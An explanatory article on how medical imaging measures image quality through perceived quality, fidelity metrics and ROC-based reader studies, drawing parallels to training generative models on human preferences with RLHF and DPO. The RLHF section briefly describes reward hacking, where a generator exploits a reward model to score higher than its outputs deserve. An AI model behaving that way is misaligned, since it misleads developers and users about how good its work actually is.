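# Perceived quality and task performance: what medical imaging teaches about testing generative models trained on human preference

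## What separates an image that looks good from one that works?

People who work with medical images use "image quality" in two senses. Perceived quality is how good an image looks to the people judging it, recorded as a rating, a ranking or a preference. Task performance is how well a person or procedure does a stated job with the image, scored against the truth. A radiologist who gives a liver scan four out of five for sharpness is reporting perceived quality. Comparing the tumours the radiologist marks on the scan with what surgeons later find measures task performance.

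How good an image looks doesn't always match how well people can perform a task with it, though both suffer when the image is too murky to read. Radiologists and medical physicists have spent decades working out how to measure task performance directly instead of inferring it from appearance. Developers of language models (programs that write text) and image generators have a related problem because they train these systems partly on which outputs people prefer.

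### Dose and noise in a CT scan

Computed tomography (CT) produces cross-sectional images of the body. An X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much radiation gets through along each path. A computer then estimates how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs X-rays, expressed in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Willemink and Noël (2018), in *The evolution of image reconstruction for CT*, put the number of US CT scans in 2015 at 80 million.

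X-rays carry a small risk of causing cancer, so hospitals try to use no more radiation than the scan needs. A standard chest CT delivers roughly 2 to 7 millisieverts (a unit of dose weighted for biological harm), according to *Improving visibility of small anatomical details* (2026). A low-dose scan delivers about 1.5, and an ultra-low-dose scan less than 0.5. The lowest ultra-low doses are about 0.05, similar to an ordinary chest X-ray.

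The price of a lower dose is noise, the random grain that covers the image. Photons reach a detector at random, in numbers that follow the Poisson distribution, for which the variance equals the mean, as Barrett, Myers and colleagues (2015), in *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose*, set out. If a detector expects $N$ photons, the actual count typically strays from $N$ by about $\sqrt{N}$, which is a relative error of $1/\sqrt{N}$. The number of photons rises in proportion to the dose, so

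$$\text{noise} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{dose}}}$$

Halving the dose therefore raises the noise by about 40% (a factor of √2), an example from McNitt-Gray's *Tradeoffs in CT Image Quality and Radiation Dose*. Halving the noise takes four times the dose. In *Obese patient imaging* (2026), scans of phantoms (artificial bodies) followed this law closely at scanner outputs of 2 milligray and above. At lower outputs the noise departed from it because sources other than the random arrival of photons, such as the detector's electronics, started to matter.

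How much noise a radiologist can tolerate depends on what they are looking for. Lung nodules stand out against air, and McNitt-Gray lists finding them among the tasks that tolerate a noisy image. Abdominal scans do not tolerate such noise. The standard American test object for faint contrast contains rods that differ from their background by about 6 HU, and the smallest, 2 mm across, are typically invisible unless the dose is very high.

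The amount of noise doesn't determine how useful an image is either. McNitt-Gray shows two images with the same standard deviation, the usual measure of noise, although one took sixteen times the tube output of the other. The high-output image went through a sharpening filter meant for bone and the other through a standard filter, so their noise differs in texture and they suit different tasks.

### From measurements to a picture

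The step from detector readings to an image is called reconstruction, and the algorithms for it fall into three families.

Filtered back projection (FBP) is a single fixed calculation. The computer spreads each measurement back along the path the X-rays took, and structures emerge where the paths cross. This alone would give a blurred picture, so the algorithm filters the measurements first. FBP is fast and predictable, but it gives a reading based on few photons the same weight as one based on many, and the filter amplifies noise. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) explains that at low dose the images turn grainy, with streaks through the shoulders and pelvis.

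In its full form, iterative reconstruction starts from a rough image, simulates the readings the scanner would have produced from such a body, compares them with the real readings, adjusts the image to reduce the difference, then repeats. It gives less weight to low-count readings and penalises roughness while preserving strong edges. Hybrid versions skip the full simulation and filter noise out of the readings and the image in several passes. Strong settings can make images look "blotchy" or "plastic", and *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (2025) adds that they may also make faint lesions harder to detect.

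Deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) uses a trained neural network for some or all of the reconstruction. Developers usually collect pairs of scans, one at low dose and one at standard dose, or simulate the low-dose scan by adding noise. They then adjust the network until its output from the low-dose scan resembles the standard-dose scan. Some networks clean up the detector readings, some clean up the finished image, and some do both. According to Qurashi's review, DLR often produces images with less noise and a more natural texture than the older methods do, but the benefits vary by algorithm, strength, dose and diagnostic task.

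The iterative approach is the oldest. According to Willemink and Noël, the first scanners used it in the early 1970s, but computers were too slow to make it practical, and FBP replaced it until the first commercial iterative product arrived in 2009.

These families rely on different assumptions about the body. Some assumption is unavoidable because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, for any scanner some features of an object do not affect the average readings, so anything an image shows of them must come from the algorithm. Iterative methods use a hand-written rule about smooth regions and sharp edges, whereas a deep learning reconstruction (DLR) network uses patterns learned from other patients' scans.

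### Three ways to judge the result

If a manufacturer claims that a new reconstruction gives an equally good image at half the dose, the meaning of the claim depends on how quality is measured. Pamela Cosman, Robert Gray and Richard Olshen faced this problem in 1994 while studying how far hospitals could compress digital images without doing harm. They distinguished three kinds of measure: computed distance from the original, subjective ratings, and the accuracy of radiologists' diagnoses. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes essentially the same division and warns that the three do not always agree.

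A fidelity metric is a computed distance between an image and a reference image. The most basic is root-mean-square error (RMSE). For an image $x$ and a reference $y$, each with $n$ pixels,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses RMSE on a logarithmic scale, relative to the largest possible pixel value $L$. It equals $20\log_{10}(L/\text{RMSE})$ decibels, so higher values mean less error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

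These metrics are easy to compute and repeatable, and they need no radiologist. But disease often occupies very few pixels. In a 512 × 512 image, a lesion might cover 60 pixels, each 10 HU darker than the liver around it. A program that erased the lesion but reproduced everything else exactly would score better on both RMSE and PSNR than one that kept the lesion but left 10 HU of noise across the image. The first would have an RMSE of about 0.15 HU, while the second would have an RMSE of 10 HU and a PSNR about 36 decibels lower.

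Real programs make less tidy errors, but similar failures have been documented. *M3-Score* (2026) cites cases from MRI, CT and X-ray imaging in which PSNR and SSIM missed local structural errors, and a finding that both understate the harm done by blurring. Both scores can also be too low. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) notes that in photographs of the retina, a small displacement between image and reference lowers the scores even when it has little effect on quality.

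In *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography*, Chen, Park and colleagues (2026) tested methods for building images from the sound that tissue gives off when a laser pulse warms it. They simulated 10,904 slices of breast tissue, a quarter of them with lesions, so they knew what each image should show. Some deep-learning methods did well on traditional metrics but often failed to recover the lesions accurately. We don't know how many lesions a radiologist would have missed, because the slices were synthetic and the detection tests relied on algorithms.

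Fidelity and human judgement can also agree. Qurashi describes tests of RED-CNN, a denoising network from 2017, in which it beat other networks on RMSE, PSNR and SSIM in simulated scans. Readers also gave it higher scores for the visibility of faint lesions in real scans, though these came from only 10 patients.

Subjective ratings need no reference image and draw on an expert reader's judgment, but they can leave out whether an image helps readers find disease. In one study from Qurashi's review, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared chest scans from 100 people. With the dose cut by 81%, images from a deep-learning method averaged 4.40 for subjective quality, compared with 1.42 for low-dose images from an iterative method and 4.30 for standard-dose images. By these ratings, the deep-learning method fully made up for the lower dose. But the participants were healthy people having check-ups,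 so the scans contained little or no disease for readers to find or miss.

Investigators measure diagnostic accuracy by giving radiologists cases whose correct diagnosis the investigators already know, then scoring the radiologists' decisions, often with an ROC curve, which plots detections against false alarms. This takes many cases and hours of expert time. According to *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024), that is the main reason researchers still use SSIM or PSNR to evaluate most programs that enhance medical images.

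### Quality as performance on a task

In 1993, Harrison Barrett and colleagues formalized the accuracy approach by defining image quality as the performance of some observer on some task. The observer is whoever or whatever makes the decision from the image, such as a radiologist, a computer program or an "ideal observer", a mathematical construct that makes the best possible use of the data. In their 2015 review, they add that one must also specify which patients the images come from. Once the task, observer and patients are fixed, one can measure quality as a number and weigh it against the risk from radiation. Barrett and colleagues argue that a metric with no link to task performance should not be used in that calculation.

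An image's quality therefore depends on the task and the observer. A noisy scan may be excellent for finding lung nodules and useless for finding faint tumours in the liver. The dependence on the observer is less obvious. An ideal observer gains nothing from denoising, because the cleaned image contains only information from the data and from general knowledge about bodies and scanners, which this observer already uses fully. Noise can hide things in the data from human readers, who are not ideal observers, so the same denoising might help them. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) builds on this point with a measure of information that image processing can increase, unlike the classical measures.

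*Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* calls task-based assessment "the accepted framework" for evaluating medical imaging systems, but an experiment can test only a few of the many reasons a doctor might order a scan. One on liver tumours leaves gallstones untested. How useful the result is depends on the choice of task, which is one reason researchers often ask radiologists to rate overall diagnostic quality instead. Such a rating covers more uses, but it doesn't establish that the image is adequate for any particular one.

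Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't fully capture what patients care about. Barrett and colleagues use a six-level hierarchy that Fryback and Thornbury published in the 1990s: technical capacity, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the diagnosis, effect on treatment, patient outcomes and benefit to society. Fidelity metrics describe the first level, while most experiments called task-based reach the second.

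### Training a model on what people prefer

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, and developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. It is hard to write a formula for a helpful answer, but fairly easy to ask someone which of two answers is better. Preference optimisation uses these judgements to train a generative model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, prefer.

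The usual starting point is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a single score, or reward, $r$, and says that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

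The formula gives each output a single reward, which implies that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must also tend to prefer A to C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as a restriction that motivates other methods, since the preferences of real groups may not follow this pattern. The formula also depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether the winning answer was right or only the better of two wrong ones.

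People can't judge every output while a generative model is being trained, so developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts which output people will prefer. For each comparison in the data, fitting lowers $-\log\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. This pushes the winner's score above the loser's. The reward model can then score outputs that no person has seen.

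In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If $\pi$ is the generator under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, the aim, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lays it out, is to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

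The KL divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is used partly because the reward model was trained on a limited set of outputs, and its scores are less trustworthy for outputs unlike them. A small $\beta$ gives the generator more freedom to produce outputs that score higher than they should, which researchers call reward hacking.

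Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. For a given reward, the generator that maximises the expression above has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Turn this around, and the reward of an output is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to one prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, which leaves a loss that involves only the two models:

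$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO is equivalent to RLHF only under certain conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines.

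The same mathematics applies to image generators. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on systems that produce images by removing noise step by step, calls the reward model a "learned judge" and describes a penalty for drifting from the original generator.

When a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness instead of preference, which amounts to training on task performance. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use of such rewards to train models to reason. Computers often can't check a summary, a piece of advice or a picture this way, so developers have to rely more on preference.

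Radiology's version of the paired comparison is the two-alternative forced choice, in which an observer looks at two images and says which one contains the lesion. The experimenter knows the answer, so the choice can be marked right or wrong. A person comparing two answers from a language model usually has no answer key. Their preference gives the reward model information about correctness if they can tell a correct answer from a merely fluent one, and about fluency if they can't. The data look the same in both cases. A radiology department whose readers give higher marks to a new reconstruction is in much the same position as a developer whose users prefer a new model. Neither can tell from the higher approval alone whether people can do more with the output.

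## How is detection performance measured?

The percentage of cases a radiologist reads correctly is a badly misleading measure of performance when disease is rare. If 5% of patients have the disease, a doctor who calls every scan normal without looking is right 95% of the time. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, used this example to explain why radiology needed a better measure. Radiology adopted one from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study radar operators and people listening for faint sounds. Lee Lusted, a radiologist, brought the theory into medicine in the 1960s. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1971, Lusted described the theory's essential feature as a curve that separates how detectable a signal is from everything else that goes into a decision.

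### Evidence and a criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that a reader reduces each image to a single number, the strength of the evidence for disease. Nobody observes this number directly, and it varies from image to image even among healthy patients. In *Human and Quasi-Bayesian Observers of Images Limited by Quantum Noise*, Myers, Wagner and colleagues attribute this variation to the random arrival of photons, differences in anatomy between patients, artefacts from incomplete data, and the limits of the observer's own vision. Over many patients, the values form two overlapping distributions, one for the healthy and one for the diseased. Myers and colleagues treat image quality as the degree of separation between them.

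The reader also has to decide how much evidence is enough to say yes. That level is called the criterion, and applying it puts every case into one of four categories.

| | Reader says yes | Reader says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Disease present** | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Disease absent** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct rejection (true negative) |

Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of diseased patients the reader calls diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy patients the reader calls healthy, so it equals one minus the false-alarm rate. Because each has its own denominator, neither depends on how common the disease is for a fixed criterion.

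The proportion of ill patients detected and the false-alarm rate both depend on the criterion, meaning how strictly doctors read the test. Metz imagines two tests on the same 1,200 patients, 200 of whom are ill. Test A finds 140 of the ill patients and raises 100 false alarms. Test B finds only 80 but raises 40 false alarms. Each is right in 87% of cases. Test B might be worse, or it might be equally good but read more strictly, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

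According to Metz, a reader's criterion depends on personal style, on how likely disease seems beforehand, and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The expected likelihood of disease causes trouble in screening, where readers who rarely see a cancer tend to require more evidence before reporting one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes laboratory attempts to reverse this shift, mostly with X-rays of baggage. Most failed, although a short period of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help.

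### Separating skill from readiness to say yes

To separate the two, suppose the evidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. If we measure the evidence in units of that standard deviation and set its mean to 0 for healthy patients, its mean for diseased patients is $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). This distance between the means is the detectability index. *Ratings Paradigm*, a chapter by the medical physicist Dev Chakraborty, starts from the same model.

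Let $c$ be the criterion, let $\Phi(x)$ be the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, and let $z$ be the inverse of $\Phi$. A false alarm occurs when a healthy patient's evidence exceeds $c$, so the false-alarm rate is

$$F = 1 - \Phi(c) = \Phi(-c), \quad \text{which gives} \quad z(F) = -c$$

A hit occurs when a diseased patient's evidence exceeds $c$. The hit rate is

$$H = \Phi(d' - c), \quad \text{which gives} \quad z(H) = d' - c$$

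Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Take two readers of the same scans.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader 1** | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| **Reader 2** | 93% | 31% | 1.48 | −0.50 | 1.97 | 0.50 |

Reader 2 finds nine more of every 100 lesions than Reader 1, but also raises 15 more false alarms in every 100 healthy patients. The two values of $d'$ are practically equal, so Reader 2 is no better at telling patients with lesions from healthy ones and just says yes on weaker evidence. A hospital that counted only lesions found would mistake Reader 2 for the better reader.

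The formula gives a $d'$ of about 1.8 for Metz's Test A and 1.5 for Test B. If the model holds, A is somewhat better, and the two accuracies happened to be equal because of how many patients were ill. Metz doesn't assume the model at that point and leaves open which test is better until someone has measured each at several criteria.

The same problem arises when comparing two ways of processing an image. If smoother scans made readers more willing to report an abnormality, sensitivity would rise even if the scans showed nothing new. In an article for *Investigative Radiology*, Metz called ROC methodology the only known basis for distinguishing a reader's ability from a tendency to "under-read" or "over-read".

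### From confidence ratings to a curve

A reader's hit rate and false-alarm rate give one point on a graph, with hit rate on the vertical axis and false-alarm rate on the horizontal. Changing the reader's criterion gives more points, which trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In principle, a reader could go through all the cases several times, using a stricter or laxer criterion each time. Because this is so laborious, investigators almost always use a method from experimental psychology in which the reader rates each case once for confidence and the investigators apply the different criteria to those ratings afterwards.

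Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a worked example. One reader rated CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The true status was abnormal for 51 patients and normal for 58.

| Ratings counted as "yes" | Hits (of 51) | False alarms (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
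| 5 only | 33 (65%) | 2 (3%) |
| 4 or 5 | 44 (86%) | 13 (22%) |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 46 (90%) | 19 (33%) |
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 48 (94%) | 25 (43%) |
| Any rating | 51 (100%) | 58 (100%) |

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. A reader who guesses has a curve that follows the diagonal and an AUC of 0.5, while a perfect reader has an AUC of 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve based on normal distributions gives 0.911, which is slightly higher because the curve bulges upwards and the straight lines run below it.

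These data also don't quite fit the simple model. If both groups had the same spread, $d'$ would be the same in every row, but it falls from about 2.2 in the top row to 1.9 and then 1.7 in the next two. The top value rests on only two false alarms, so chance may explain some of the fall. But $d'$ would also fall like this if the evidence varied more among diseased patients than among healthy ones, which seems plausible, since some tumours are glaring and others barely visible. Metz's version of the model therefore has a second parameter, the ratio of the two spreads. When the spreads differ, a $d'$ calculated from a single point depends partly on the criterion, so the AUC is the safer summary.

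Metz describes an experiment in which a senior radiologist and two physicists looked for the shadow of a 2 mm plastic bead on X-ray film. Two of the combinations of film and screen required the same exposure of the patient, but one gave a clearly higher ROC curve for all three observers. The method therefore showed that this combination was better for finding small, faint objects at equal dose.

An ROC curve measures the observer and the technology together, so a low curve could be due to either. Two curves can also cross, which means one system is better for strict readers and the other for lax ones. The AUC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all criteria, including ones no clinic would use.

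### A choice between two images

The AUC also equals the proportion of correct answers in a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, where the observer picks which of two images contains the lesion.

The proof starts with one healthy image, whose evidence we call $x$. The chance that a randomly chosen diseased image has stronger evidence is the hit rate of a reader whose criterion is $x$. We then average this chance over all healthy images. Equal steps along the horizontal axis of the ROC graph contain equal shares of the healthy images, so the average is the mean height of the curve, which equals the area under it because the axis has length 1. David Green and John Swets proved this result in their work on the psychology of perception, and Hanley and McNeil stress that it requires no assumption about the shape of the two humps.

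Pairing each of the 51 abnormal scans in the table with each of the 58 normal ones makes 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan has the higher rating in 2,487 of them, the normal scan has the higher rating in 161, and the two are tied in 310. If each tie counts as half, the score is 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, which equals the area under the curve when its points are joined by straight lines. This score is the Wilcoxon statistic. The rating method thus simulates 2,958 forced choices from only 109 readings.

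The normal model now supplies a formula. The observer is right when the diseased image's evidence minus the healthy image's evidence is above zero. That difference has mean $d'$ and variance $1 + 1 = 2$, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This comes to 0.92 for both readers in the earlier example. Shown one scan with a lesion and one without, either reader would pick the scan with the lesion about 92 times in 100. Their different criteria have no effect here, because each reader only has to say which scan looks more suspicious, not whether it looks suspicious enough.

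A preference vote has the same format and similar mathematics. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models also turns a difference between two scores into a probability, but with a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$. If radiologists preferred one reconstruction to another in 92% of pairs, an analyst could convert that into a separation of about 2, just as for lesions, but it would measure a difference in appeal. If an artefact fools the readers in a detection test, their score drops, perhaps to below 50%. In a preference vote, the same readers would choose the image with the artefact, and the analyst would record a win for it. Metz points out that nobody can determine the quality of diagnostic decisions without the correct answers.

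A reader test can have correct answers and still not measure detection. *Generation of Heterogeneous PET Images from Uniform Organ Activity Maps* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes artificial PET scans (images of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer). In a forced choice between real and artificial scans, four readers were right about 50% of the time, so they couldn't tell the two apart. This was the aim, but it doesn't show that a tumour would be equally easy to find in both, and the original scans had no visible lesions. In a separate test, Li and colleagues inserted the same simulated tumour into the real and artificial versions of each scan, then had a computer program outline it.

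### Finding the lesion in the right place

Conventional ROC analysis uses one rating per patient of whether disease is present anywhere. Suppose a patient has a tumour in the left lobe of the liver, and the reader overlooks it but gives the scan a 5 because of a harmless blood vessel on the right. The investigators record a confident hit. In *The FROC paradigm*, Chakraborty calls this being "right for the wrong reason" and argues that such lucky hits add noise to the results, so a study needs more patients to detect the same difference. The problem doesn't arise for a disease that spreads through the whole lung, but most of what radiologists look for is in a specific place.

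Localisation ROC (LROC) is the simplest way to make ROC analysis account for location. The reader gives each image one rating and marks the most suspicious spot, even if the image looks normal. A detection counts only if the mark is close to the lesion. The method works only when each image has at most one lesion.

Free-response ROC (FROC) lets the reader mark as many places as seem suspicious and rate each one. The name comes from a 1961 experiment in which James Egan and colleagues had listeners press a button whenever they heard a tone in noise, without telling them how many tones to expect. In the late 1970s Philip Bunch and colleagues applied the method to X-ray images. According to Chakraborty, they drilled 10 to 20 tiny holes in each of ten Teflon sheets and covered the sheets with a block of plastic to make the holes harder to see. They told the observers only that a sheet held between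 0 and 30 holes. A mark counted as correct if it fell within about 1 mm of a hole.

In patients, how close a mark must be to count is a matter of judgement. Chakraborty advises against a rigid rule. He suggests that for a round nodule 10 mm across, a mark within 10 mm of the centre should count, and that an independent radiologist should decide doubtful cases.

The vertical axis of a FROC graph is the share of all lesions that the reader marked correctly. The horizontal axis is the average number of false marks per case, which can exceed 1 (35 false marks on 21 cases average 1.67) and has no upper limit. The area under the curve therefore has no natural scale. *Extracolonic findings* sets out the usual solution, which is to count only the highest-rated false mark on each case so that the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. This gives the alternative FROC (AFROC) curve.

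JAFROC is a statistical method for comparing such results. The J stands for jackknife, a way of estimating uncertainty by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating. *Computer-aided detection of brain metastasis on 3D MR imaging* defines the JAFROC score as the probability that a lesion receives a higher rating than a false mark, with unmarked lesions counted too. This is again a forced-choice score, but it compares places within images instead of whole images. A reader who finds one of two tumours no longer gets full credit for the patient. Patients with many lesions could dominate the total, so *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, a study of chest X-rays, used a weighted version that divides each patient's weight equally among that patient's lesions.

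The gain in precision can be large. In one comparison from *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer* (2008), statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 24% with ROC analysis and 41% with JAFROC. The same work discourages any use of ROC analysis for localisation studies.

At least for simple images, however, Metz and colleagues found that observers' ordinary ROC curves predicted how well they could say which quarter of an image contained a signal. They also derived a similar prediction for images with several lesions of the same kind. In 1996 Richard Swensson generalised the idea in *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*, with a model that fits the ROC and LROC curves together, and tried it on radiologists searching chest films for nodules. If such models were right, recording location would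 mostly make the measurement more precise without changing which system performs better. But extending Swensson's model to several marks per image requires assuming that a reader's ability and criterion stay the same across images and from one mark to the next, which is doubtful once the reader has found a tumour.

### Objections to confidence ratings

In their work on image compression, Cosman, Gray and Olshen wanted to measure diagnostic accuracy without conventional ROC analysis. They objected that radiologists don't normally grade their suspicions from 1 to 5, so an experiment that requires this tests artificial behaviour. They also objected that the standard methods of fitting and comparing ROC curves assume normal distributions, which real readings may not follow. Their third objection was that specificity can't be calculated when a scan can contain any number of lesions, because there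 is no way to count the absent ones. They preferred to have radiologists mark abnormalities much as they would at work, and then to report sensitivity and positive predictive value, the share of marks that were correct.

Free-response methods answer the last objection because they count false marks per case. The complaint about rating scales is harder to dismiss. Mammographers grade suspicion in their reports, but as Chakraborty notes, they do so after further imaging, and at screening they decide only whether to recall the woman. Cosman and colleagues instead chose sensitivity and predictive value, but both change with the reader's criterion, and predictive value also changes with the prevalence of disease.

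Hanley and McNeil point out that the AUC depends only on how the reader orders the cases, so the evidence can follow any distribution. A normal distribution is assumed only when fitting a smooth curve, which changed the result by less than 0.02 in their example. They add that a large body of data from psychology and medical imaging fits the normal model reasonably well. Swets argues that every way of scoring hits and false alarms involves assumptions, so anyone who replaces ROC analysis with a simpler index has adopted a different model, perhaps without knowing it.

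Later evidence partly revived the objection. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) compared readings of CT scans of the colon with and without software that points out possible polyps. The readers' confidence scores violated many of the assumptions behind ROC methods, and the choice of ROC method changed the AUC more than the software did. A likely reason is that readers who see nothing suspicious have little to grade. Chakraborty estimates that readers mark nothing on about 90% of screening mammograms. If most healthy cases share the lowest rating, the measured points bunch at the left of the graph, and each method has to extrapolate the rest of the curve. The definition of the AUC doesn't assume normal distributions, but an estimate of it from such data can depend heavily on that assumption.

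Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, proposed replacing the AUC with net benefit, which weighs extra lesions found against extra false alarms. Consider Reader 1 and Reader 2 from earlier. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, Reader 2 would find four or five more cancers than Reader 1 among 10,000 women and raise about 1,500 more false alarms. Reader 2's criterion is better only if missing a cancer is worse than raising about 330 false alarms. The choice of criterion matters a great deal to a screening programme, but the AUC does not inform it.

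Net benefit, however, depends on both the information in an image and its readers' bias toward calling a case positive. This makes it useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, but less useful to a physicist asking whether a new reconstruction preserves faint lesions. For the physicist's question, *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis in Medical Imaging* (2008), a report from the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements, recommends the AUC and the detectability index because they don't depend on that bias. A study can report the whole ROC curve along with the point on it where its readers operated.

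## How is a reader study designed so that its result can be trusted?

A reader study is an experiment that scores readers against known diagnoses. To compare two ways of producing an image, investigators typically have the same readers judge images of the same patients produced both ways, then compare the AUCs. Investigators can calculate an AUC from almost any set of readings, so the result of a careless study can look as precise as that of a careful one. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out many of the precautions needed. The FDA wrote it for makers of software that marks suspicious places on scans, but most of the advice applies to any comparison of images.

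### The question and the endpoint

The endpoint is the measurement used to judge whether a study succeeded. Investigators should choose it before anyone reads a case, because the result can depend on the endpoint. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, software assistance raised the AUC modestly but did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy. If the investigators had chosen the endpoint after seeing these results, they could have called the study either a success or a failure.

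FDA recommends an ROC measure such as the AUC for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Those two should come from a decision the reader would make in practice, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests, rather than from a cut-off the analyst later applies to the ratings. Gallas, Chen and colleagues followed this pattern in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, which compared digital mammograms with film ones in five laboratory studies. Each reader first decided whether to recall the patient, then scored that decision on a 101-point scale, so the actual recall decisions fall exactly on each reader's ROC curve. This partly answers Cosman's objection to rating scales, because the radiologist still makes the ordinary clinical decision first.

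### Choosing the cases

Three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Investigators would need to screen about 14,000 women to collect 50 cancers. The Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which compared digital with film mammography in real screening, enrolled 49,528. Few manufacturers can afford a trial that large, so most investigators use enrichment, which means adding diseased cases until they make up a large share of the set.

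FDA allows enrichment and "stress tests" that favour difficult cases, provided such patients are among those the product is meant for. Readers will find an obvious tumour in either image, so difficult cases are more informative about whether one image is better. But the measured benefit then applies to difficult cases and may overstate the benefit to ordinary patients. FDA advises against choosing cases by how the product performed on them. For example, testing a denoising program only on lesions that remained visible after denoising would exclude any lesions the program had erased, which would bias the result in its favour.

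The test cases should also be separate from the ones used to develop the product. Even a separate set becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers who see its results can adjust the product to suit it. FDA discourages reuse, and asks companies that do reuse cases to limit how often they do so, log every access and let developers see only summary results.

### Establishing the truth

The reference standard is the best available determination of whether each patient has the disease, made independently of the readings under test. It might come from a biopsy, a later scan, a period of follow-up or an expert panel. Diseased and healthy patients often need different methods, since surgeons don't biopsy people who seem well. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) used 50 mammograms from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 50 from women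 with no evidence of cancer for at least two more years.

Verification bias can badly distort a study's results. It arises when patients whom radiologists flag are more likely than others to have their true diagnosis checked. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and radiologists flag 80 of them. If doctors biopsy all 80 but only 2 of the other 20, they will confirm 82 cancers, and sensitivity will appear to be 98% (80 of 82) instead of 80%.

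Wrong answers in the reference standard do a different kind of damage. Let $a$ be the share of cases labelled diseased that are really healthy, and $b$ the share labelled healthy that are really diseased. If the mislabelled cases look like typical members of their true group, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1 - a - b)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With 10% errors in each group, a true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82 and a true gain of 0.05 as 0.04, so two methods look more alike than they are. Errors that depend on the images are worse. If an expert panel judged the truth only from the denoised scans, it would count a lesion erased by denoising as absent, and then mark readers of the original scans wrong for finding it. When experts supply the truth, FDA asks how many there were and how the investigators resolved disagreements, and says that those experts should not also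 serve as readers.

### Blinding, order and memory

Blinding means withholding any information that could sway readers. The radiologists in Gallas and colleagues' study did not see the patients' histories, the original reports, the diagnoses or one another's scores. Blinding readers to the type of image is harder, because a radiologist can sometimes recognise the reconstruction from its texture even when the scan is unlabelled. A reader who expects the new method to be better may then read its images more confidently.

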